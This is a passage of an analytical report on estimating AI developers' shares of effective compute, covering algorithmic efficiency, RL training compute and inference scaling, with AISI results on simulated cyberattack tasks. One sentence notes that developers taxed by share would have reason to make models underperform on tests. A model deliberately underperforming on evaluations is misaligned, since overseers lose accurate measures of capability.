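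Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the data and the algorithms separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training method and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had made training 12.0× more efficient, while better methods had made it 3.7× more efficient.

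The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44× over six years. That is 1.9× a year, far below the sixfold estimate. Part of the gap may come from private methods at the leading labs, which the experiment couldn't include. Another part probably comes from the small size of the models tested, since DeepSeek-V3 used over 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of them.

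### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to relate the words of a text to one another. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

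Patel and Han think their experiment understates the benefit of better methods because many advances in architecture made it possible to use more compute, by keeping training from becoming unstable or impossibly slow. Better data may matter less at large scale. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

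The formula E = A × C treats A as a fixed property of the developer, which is a problem if algorithmic gains depend on scale. In that case, A changes with C, and two companies using identical methods at different scales have different efficiencies.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can depend on scale. If mixture-of-experts improves efficiency by 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4× at 10²⁵, and the benefit grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3.1× at 10²⁴. If two developers train at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and both adopt the technique, it helps the larger one slightly more, raising its share of their combined effective compute from 91 to 93 percent.

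Davidson asks a different question, whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more computing hardware. Measurements of past progress might exaggerate the chance of this, because training runs were growing while the algorithms improved. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of about 3.3×. But if it had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5×.

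Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements, so he expects the bias to be small. He also wants companies to publish the data needed to check this. His argument is reassuring for a company tracking its own progress, but it doesn't help much with comparing two developers whose training runs differ in size by a factor of ten or more.

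### Why only differences between developers matter

Suppose each developer's efficiency has two parts:

A(i) = G × a(i)

G is the part of algorithmic efficiency that comes from what every developer knows, through published papers, public datasets and ideas that staff take with them when they change jobs. The other part, a(i), comes from what only developer i has. G cancels out of the corrected share, as does an estimating error common to all developers. If every developer becomes six times as efficient in a year, all their models improve but their shares stay the same.

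It would therefore be a mistake to correct compute shares with an industry-wide rate like 6× a year. The rate does matter when some developers are ahead of others, because it determines how much more efficient a given lead makes them. If efficiency grows 6× a year, a developer that is three months ahead has an A 6^(1/4) ≈ 1.6 times its rivals'. The table shows that developer's share if it has four rivals, all level with each other, and all five developers have equal training compute. Without the lead, its share would be 20 percent.

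| Yearly efficiency growth | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 25% | 32% |
| 6× | 28% | 38% |
| 20× | 35% | 53% |

Comparing models from different dates requires the same conversion. In the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, progress at 6× a year would have raised every developer's efficiency about 2.1×. That leaves a factor of about 5.5 between the two companies, instead of 12. Part of the remaining gap was due to Meta's choice of design, since it could have built a mixture-of-experts model in 2024. Once Meta adopted that design, the advantage should be counted in G.

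There is some evidence that large gains reach developers one at a time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the top scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL to teach models to reason caused both, and that Anthropic began using it later. If so, OpenAI had a large private advantage for about a year before much of the method became common knowledge.

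Outsiders often can't tell what a private advantage consists of. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusually large jump in capability, the company credited human research and said it couldn't give details. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, adds that greater training compute was probably also a factor. Outsiders have neither figure, so they can't divide the improvement between A and C.

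### Estimating A for each developer

Inferring A from capability avoids this problem, but it makes the compute figures unnecessary. If two models are equally capable and one used a quarter of the compute, its developer's A must be four times as high. In the model used by Ho and colleagues, capability is k × ln(E), where E is effective compute, so anyone who knows k can calculate a developer's share of effective compute from capability scores alone.

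Their scores for three models from mid-2025 were 2.65 for GPT-5, 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.26 for Claude Opus 4. These are the resulting shares of effective compute, using the average k and the values from two of the Llama families:

| | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The calculation uses no information about how any of the three was trained. It also turns modest differences in benchmark scores into large differences in share. Ho and colleagues judged the leading labs to be within a few months of one another. Yet a gap of 0.2 units, about the spread of their top ten models, corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in effective compute.

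These shares are not very reliable. The values of k come from Llama models, which, unlike these three, were not trained to reason at length. Benchmarks also favour some developers. Claude models did better than their overall scores would predict on a coding test and worse on a test that required understanding images, so a different choice of benchmarks would change Anthropic's share, perhaps by a lot.

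Correcting the share for algorithmic efficiency removes much of compute's appeal as a measure. A developer can't know its efficiency factor, A, until it has tested the finished model, and if its share determined what it paid, it would have a reason to make the model underperform.

An auditor could run each developer's training method on a small scale and compare the results, instead of relying on finished models. This would measure algorithmic efficiency directly and make it harder for developers to hide a good method. But it would miss gains that appear only at large scale, and it would require developers to hand over their most valuable secrets.

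### Efficiency bought with R&D compute

Developers need a lot of compute to test ideas for better algorithms. An increase in A this year may therefore largely reflect the compute a developer used for experiments last year.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

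METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

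The data also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. An outsider's estimate of Anthropic's A from its public models would probably lag behind the true value.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Efficiency is the likely source, which is consistent with Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated recent progress. A share based on training compute would therefore have missed most of the change.

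If training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and industry-wide rates give a similar result. When compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute grows 30×. Two years of progress in one would mean 30², or 900×. Compute would still supply only 5× of that, so efficiency would have to supply the other 180×, which is 2.9 times its old rate on a log scale. A 180-fold gain in a year is hard to believe, so the fixed relationship between compute and capability probably doesn't hold well for the newest models.

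METR's tentative guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, by helping researchers work faster. Tadepalli replies that this gives too little credit to compute, and uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them K times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. If the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI was this combined effect, AI itself accounts for 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent of the acceleration and R&D compute for 36 percent.

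This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its training runs. Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. In the first half of 2026, its spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers was nearly three times the 2025 rate, though higher prices may account for some of the increase.

The weakest assumption is that the company's R&D compute grows as fast as its researchers' productivity. Chips are scarce, and moving them from customers to experiments costs revenue. If the company increased compute only by a factor of the square root of K, AI's part would be 57 percent instead of 44. The exponents are uncertain too, and the formula assumes that a company can always make up for a shortage of compute with more labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes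 a continuing debate about that last assumption. If labour and compute are strong complements, extra researchers without extra chips add very little, and the case for counting R&D compute is stronger.

Greenblatt's formula can also be used to estimate the lead a developer gains from extra R&D compute. If two developers have equal staff and equal training compute, but one has twice as much compute for research, that developer's software progress is 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. If the other developer's efficiency grows 6× in a year, the faster developer's grows about 11.6×. Assuming they start at the same level and the faster developer keeps its discoveries secret, it ends the year with 66 percent of their combined effective compute.

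If the rival can copy all of the first developer's algorithmic improvements, each again has 50 percent of effective compute, so this measure doesn't show whose R&D produced the improvements. The first developer's share of R&D compute would still be 67 percent. But multiplying R&D compute by algorithmic efficiency (A) would count the same experiments twice, once as compute used and again as the efficiency they produced.

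## Counting compute spent on reinforcement learning

A training total such as 10²⁶ FLOP usually includes both pretraining and RL. Heim and Koessler considered it usual for later training to use about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, but RL now exceeds that share at several companies. An operation used for RL can also add far more or far less capability than one used for pretraining.

### Where the operations go

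Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, divide their chips into two groups, one that generates text and one that updates the model. One step of their basic maths run goes like this:

1. The generating chips run the model on 48 maths problems, 16 times each. That makes 768 attempts, each up to about 14,000 tokens long and mostly reasoning.
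2. A checker scores the final answers.
3. The software subtracts the average score for each problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training chips adjust the parameters so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and the others less likely. The generating chips then switch to the new parameters.

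Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, as in pretraining. If the model learns from every token it generates, an RL stage with T generated tokens needs

C ≈ 8 × N × T

For the 8-billion-parameter model that Khatri and colleagues used most, a step in which every attempt ran to full length would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

By this formula, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations, but it usually takes most of the chip time. The model generates one token at a time, rather than processing whole passages at once as in pretraining. The chips have to read its parameters from memory for each token, so much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle.

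Generation can also take most of the operations, because many attempts teach the model nothing. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero, and Khatri and colleagues drop that problem from the update. Once a model learns from fewer than a third of the tokens it generates, generation takes more operations than updating does. Some tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, and grading them with a second model adds more operations.

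### Why outsiders struggle to estimate it

Estimating RL compute requires a token count, as in pretraining, but in RL that count is the number of steps multiplied by the problems per step, the attempts per problem and the average length of an attempt. Developers rarely publish all four numbers. Length is especially hard to guess, because it changes during training and varies enormously between tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, mentions attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nesov used prices to get a rough idea of the size of Anthropic's models, but prices can't be used to estimate any of these four numbers.

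Benchmark scores don't help much in estimating RL compute either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on reasoning tests after an RL stage that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts at less than 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute. That estimate depends on an average attempt length of 10,000 tokens, which Epoch AI read off the middle of a graph. Before the RL stage, the model learned from worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so some of the RL behind its scores took place at another company.

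Estimates of the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1 models differ about fivefold, even though DeepSeek is unusually open. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute for pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The formula above gives nearly the same total, since 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³. But Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek, report that RL for R1-Zero, a sister model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of what pretraining the base model took.

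Epoch AI also uses the one-fifth figure for R1-Zero, which is hard to reconcile with the chip-hours. Performing 6 × 10²³ operations in 100,000 chip-hours would require each chip to run about five times as fast as DeepSeek's chips did in pretraining, and RL normally runs slower than pretraining. The lower figure is probably more accurate.

### The early gains

The first reasoning models showed that a small amount of RL could substantially improve performance. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in a set of competition maths, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra training compute, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure. Part of the gain came from the extra compute o1 uses when it answers.

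Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have raised capability very little. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, 10 percent more compute raises capability by about as much as eleven days of progress at the frontier.

R1-Zero is the other standard example. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI called this improvement transformative and put the RL compute at a fifth of the base model's compute. If the chip-hour figures are right, the RL used less than a twentieth.

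Epoch AI has also measured the 2024 acceleration in top ECI scores that nostalgebraist suspects RL caused. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90 percent interval 1.3 to 3.1). The analysis covers 149 models up to December 2025, but only 17 of them set a new record. Epoch AI also compared its two-rate fit only with a single straight line, not with smooth exponential growth.

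Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL. However, the 90 percent interval for the turning point ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of these models. RL could still be the cause, because the method forces the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in scores late in 2024 would make the turning point look earlier than it was. But other causes may have contributed.

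### What an RL operation buys

A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may get only a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. However, that information is about whether the model succeeded at a task, which predicting text doesn't directly teach.

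RL works in large part by changing which of its existing methods a model uses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 240 questions to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on maths problems, collecting 16 answers to each question each time. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the answers after RL took an approach that none of the original model's 16 answers had taken, although a larger sample from the original model might have included some of those approaches.

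The benefits also vary across tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer that spends its RL compute on coding may therefore make its model much more useful for hacking but no more useful for biology, and a FLOP total doesn't show which capabilities improved.

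A developer gets more from RL if it has a good base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained small models on records of human games with 11 compute budgets, and the models with more pretraining performed better at the start of RL. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Two developers can therefore use the same amount of RL compute and get very different results.

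### RL's portion of training compute

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are a mixture of disclosures and guesses.

| Model | Released | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2%, all post-training | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10–100% | Epoch AI's guess |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1–100%, all post-training | Epoch AI's guess |
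| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570%, including other added training | Cursor's statement |

Epoch AI's upper figure for Grok 4's RL compute comes from a slide at xAI's launch that seemed to show as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's o3. Its total for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the geometric mean of the high and low cases, which differ by a factor of about 1.7. The estimated size of the largest training run in Epoch AI's database therefore depends partly on a guess about RL.

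Composer 2.5 is the clearest case of later training using more compute than pretraining. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. Some of that was continued pretraining on code, so RL's share is unknown. Digital Applied reports that for an earlier version, Composer 1.5, Cursor increased RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model, and that post-training then took more compute than pretraining had. But these are specialised models built on another developer's base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published this split for their flagship models.

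According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Epoch AI's database lists training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If all of this is right, training after GPT-4o made up about 40 percent of GPT-5's total. That share is very uncertain, since the range for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

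### The end of tenfold growth

OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that RL compute generally grew about 10× every three to five months in 2025.

This growth can't have lasted. Suppose a leading model's RL stage took 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2025, about ten times what R1-Zero's chip-hours imply. Even at 10× every five months, that stage would take 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2026. That is a hundred times the upper limit Anthropic gave for the total training compute of most of its 2026 models, and two thirds of what Anthropic's entire chip fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed in a year.

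DeepSeek's RL compute grew far more slowly. It rose from 3.75 percent of pretraining compute in January 2025 to more than 10 percent in December, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Unless the December figure was far above 10 percent, that is a few-fold increase, whereas the faster trend would have produced more than a hundredfold increase over the same period.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the growth in RL compute would slow within about a year. While RL compute is 1 percent of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9 percent. Ord points out that once the two stages use equal compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as training compute in general.

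### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how performance depends on RL compute. They found that the fraction of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A here is the ceiling the run approaches, not algorithmic efficiency. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, a run achieves 9 percent of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid and 91 percent at ten times C_mid. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. A curve fitted to the first half of the largest run predicted the second half well.

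The ceiling depends on the method, model and set of problems, and developers can raise it. Using higher precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one test. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised it. When Composer began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor gave it harder ones. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. DeepSeek was still seeing steady gains when its RL budget passed 10 percent of its pretraining budget.

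Predicting when a run will level off is also hard. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. By step 350, the model trained only on maths had stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code had levelled off.

Ord is more pessimistic. He calculates from OpenAI's charts that 100 times as much RL compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. He estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute.

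Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the charts contain few data points, and that better algorithms and tasks have probably improved the returns since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of an older one. The figure of a million is therefore unreliable. But Ord's point about cost doesn't depend on it, because RL is no longer cheap once it uses about as much compute as pretraining, however good the algorithm is.

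### Equal totals, unequal models

Suppose every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points of capability, and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5. Two developers each use 10²⁶ FLOP in total:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| RL | 0.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of total compute | 50% | 50% |
| Capability relative to A | 0 | +5.6 points |

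B loses 0.9 points by pretraining less than A and gains 6.5 points from its RL. A would need 3.6 times as much pretraining to match B through pretraining alone. If we measure effective compute this way, B's share is 78 percent.

Spending a larger share on RL helps only up to a point. A third developer that spent 90 percent of the same total on RL would end up slightly below A, because its base model would be much weaker. On these numbers the best split is one third RL, and nobody could tell from the total alone how close a developer is to that split.

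### Separate figures, weights or a plain sum

The simplest remedy is for developers to report pretraining and RL compute separately. In the example, A would have 55 percent of the pretraining compute and 5 percent of the RL compute, which shows that the two companies are doing different things. Anyone who needs a single share would still have to combine the two figures.

Reporting separate figures also requires a rule for work that falls between the stages. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first used RL to train specialist models in areas such as maths and coding, then used those models to generate training data for the final model. An RL figure that covered only the final model's own RL could omit most of the specialists' training.

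Another option is to weight each RL operation by how much capability it adds. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* offers a starting point by treating o1's improvement over GPT-4o as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The weight could be the amount of extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement, divided by the RL compute. But this weight changes as RL grows. In the example, an extra RL operation adds as much capability as about 50 pretraining operations for A, 2 for B, and only about a twentieth of one for the developer that spends 90 percent of its compute on RL. The weight also depends on the base model, the training method and the choice of test. A regulator would have to measure capability to set a new weight for each model, so it might as well use the capability scores directly.

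The last option is to add RL and pretraining compute without weighting either, as Epoch AI does in its estimates and as the AI Act and SB 53 do in law. Epoch AI warns that this plain sum could become a worse guide to capability as RL grows. That would be true if RL kept its early returns at larger scale. If returns diminish, the sum is more likely to become a better guide. A developer that allocates its compute well will keep moving it to RL until an extra operation adds about as much capability in either stage, and counting operations equally is then roughly right. The plain sum was probably most misleading in late 2024, when o1 had used a few percent more training compute than GPT-4o.

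The best way to calculate a compute share for now is probably to use the plain sum and publish the RL figure beside it. The sum is reasonable if developers have similar RL fractions, and the RL figure shows when they don't. Developers could make the RL figure much easier to check by also publishing how many tokens their models generated during RL and how many of those they trained on.

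## Deciding how to treat compute used to run models

RL teaches a model to reason at length, but whoever runs the model decides how long it reasons on a given task. Training totals don't include the compute used for that reasoning.

It matters in two ways. A user can spend more on a single task, by letting the model reason for longer, make repeated attempts or work as a team of agents. A user can also run many copies at once on different tasks. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter in use, so

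inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens per task) × (number of tasks)

Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if one model needs 100 times as much inference per task as another to reach the same level of ability, a developer with a fixed number of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it.

Running a model on a single task takes far less compute than training it. Nesov's revised guess is that Claude Opus 4.x uses 450 billion parameters per token. A task of 50 million tokens would then take about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Nesov thinks it took to train the model. But serving millions of customers can take far more compute than training did.

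### What happened when AISI raised the limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several experiments on this in 2026. In March, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated network attacks. Performance rose steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

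*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study. It tested 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. Each run had a limit of 5 to 100 million tokens. When the text grew too long for a model to handle, the software replaced the older part with a summary. Models could also keep submitting new answers. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the researchers told the models whether each answer was right.

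| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
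| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Scores on the programming tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the small usual budget.

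Hacking performance improved most consistently with larger token limits. On 71 short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8 percent of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. AISI also used a 32-step simulated attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview leveled off on this test before the 100 million token limit, after completing most of the steps on average, so the lack of a plateau seen in March doesn't hold for every model.

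AISI converted the short-task results into time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made progress look faster. According to the news site The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. So the gap between two developers depends on the budget used to compare them. METR (2026) concludes more generally that a score at one fixed level of spending is not a satisfactory measure if returns don't level off. Shares of effective compute calculated from benchmark scores have the same problem.

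Extra inference also helps more when a model can find out whether it has failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker's AI agent can usually see whether a break-in worked, but checking a pathogen design takes laboratory work. Extra inference therefore probably raises the risk of cyberattacks more than the risk of biological attacks.

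Some growth in inference compute does not boost capability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A developer whose customers give its models week-long projects will use a lot of inference compute even if its models are no better than a rival's.

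Running an agent for longer eventually brings diminishing returns. A useful baseline is to run separate attempts and keep the best. If one group makes ten times as many attempts as another, with equal skill, the best attempt comes from the larger group 10 times out of 11. Those odds of 10 to 1 equal 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at the largest budgets each gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Past that point, it is better to use the tokens on new attempts than to continue the same one, provided someone can tell which attempt is best.

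### Gains beyond the training budget

Suppose a model never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens on any task during RL. Extra tokens might help it only up to 100,000, or they might keep helping at a million or a billion. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls the second possibility "compute extrapolation".

Tillman's exact definition avoids letting one unusually long training task set the limit. Let N be the compute per task such that 99 percent of training compute goes to tasks that use N or less. A model shows compute extrapolation if it keeps improving when it gets more than N at test time. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would have given:

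performance at x = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N))

Here x is the compute spent on the task and f is the curve fitted to results below N. If a model gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute up to N and 5 points beyond N, p is 0.5. If it stopped improving at N, p is 0.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved with longer reasoning only up to the budgets they were trained on, and that labs began to get models to improve reliably beyond those budgets within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. The claim about early models has decent support. The 2025 paper *e3* found that most reasoning models did not keep improving beyond their training budgets, although training a model to try, check and revise several approaches could change that. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small models with RL under limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They became more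 accurate within the limit but lost some of the benefit from longer reasoning. Two developers could therefore use equal RL compute and end up with models that respond quite differently to extra inference.

The second half is harder to check, because developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. AISI's gains at 50 million tokens look like extrapolation if other companies' training attempts run to about hundreds of thousands of tokens, the length Cursor mentions for Composer 2.5. But AISI's totals count what a model reads as well as what it writes, and the labs whose models it tested may train on much longer tasks than Cursor does.

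If extrapolation is common, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. A user with enough chips could get a model to perform well beyond anything its developer saw in training, and possibly beyond anything they tested.

### Exchanging training for inference

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives an exchange rate between the two. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens. Those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Saving nine tenths of the training compute thus took about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the two token counts give 1.2.)

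At that rate, ten times as much inference has about the same effect as 7 times as much training, which is consistent with Ord's estimate of 3 to 10 times. The rate may be even more favourable to inference if we count operations instead of tokens, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller. If the weaker model has a third as many parameters, processing 14 times as many tokens takes less than 5 times as many operations.

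Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using equally good methods, and have identical chips for inference. A allows only a small number of tokens per task, while B allows 14 times as many. Suppose also that the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute holds one step further up the scale.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training compute | 50% | 50% |
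| Share of inference compute | 50% | 50% |
| Tokens per task | 1 unit | 14 units |
| Tasks per day | 1.4 million | 100,000 |
| Performs like a model trained with | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

B's system is more worrying if a catastrophe depends on solving one very hard problem, and A's is more worrying if it depends on a great many agents acting at once. Neither total shows this difference, which comes entirely from the limits the developers set. A could match B tomorrow by raising its limit, and so could a thief who stole A's model and had enough chips.

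There are limits to how far inference compute can replace training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that extra inference would close that gap, because scores levelled off in every period of the data and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. How much inference can make up for training also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 9 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained 5 times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming but less on a test of customer-service tasks. However, this analysis covers only single runs, not repeated attempts, on fairly short tests. AISI's results on hacking suggest that inference can make up for more training on longer tasks.

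### The gap in the law

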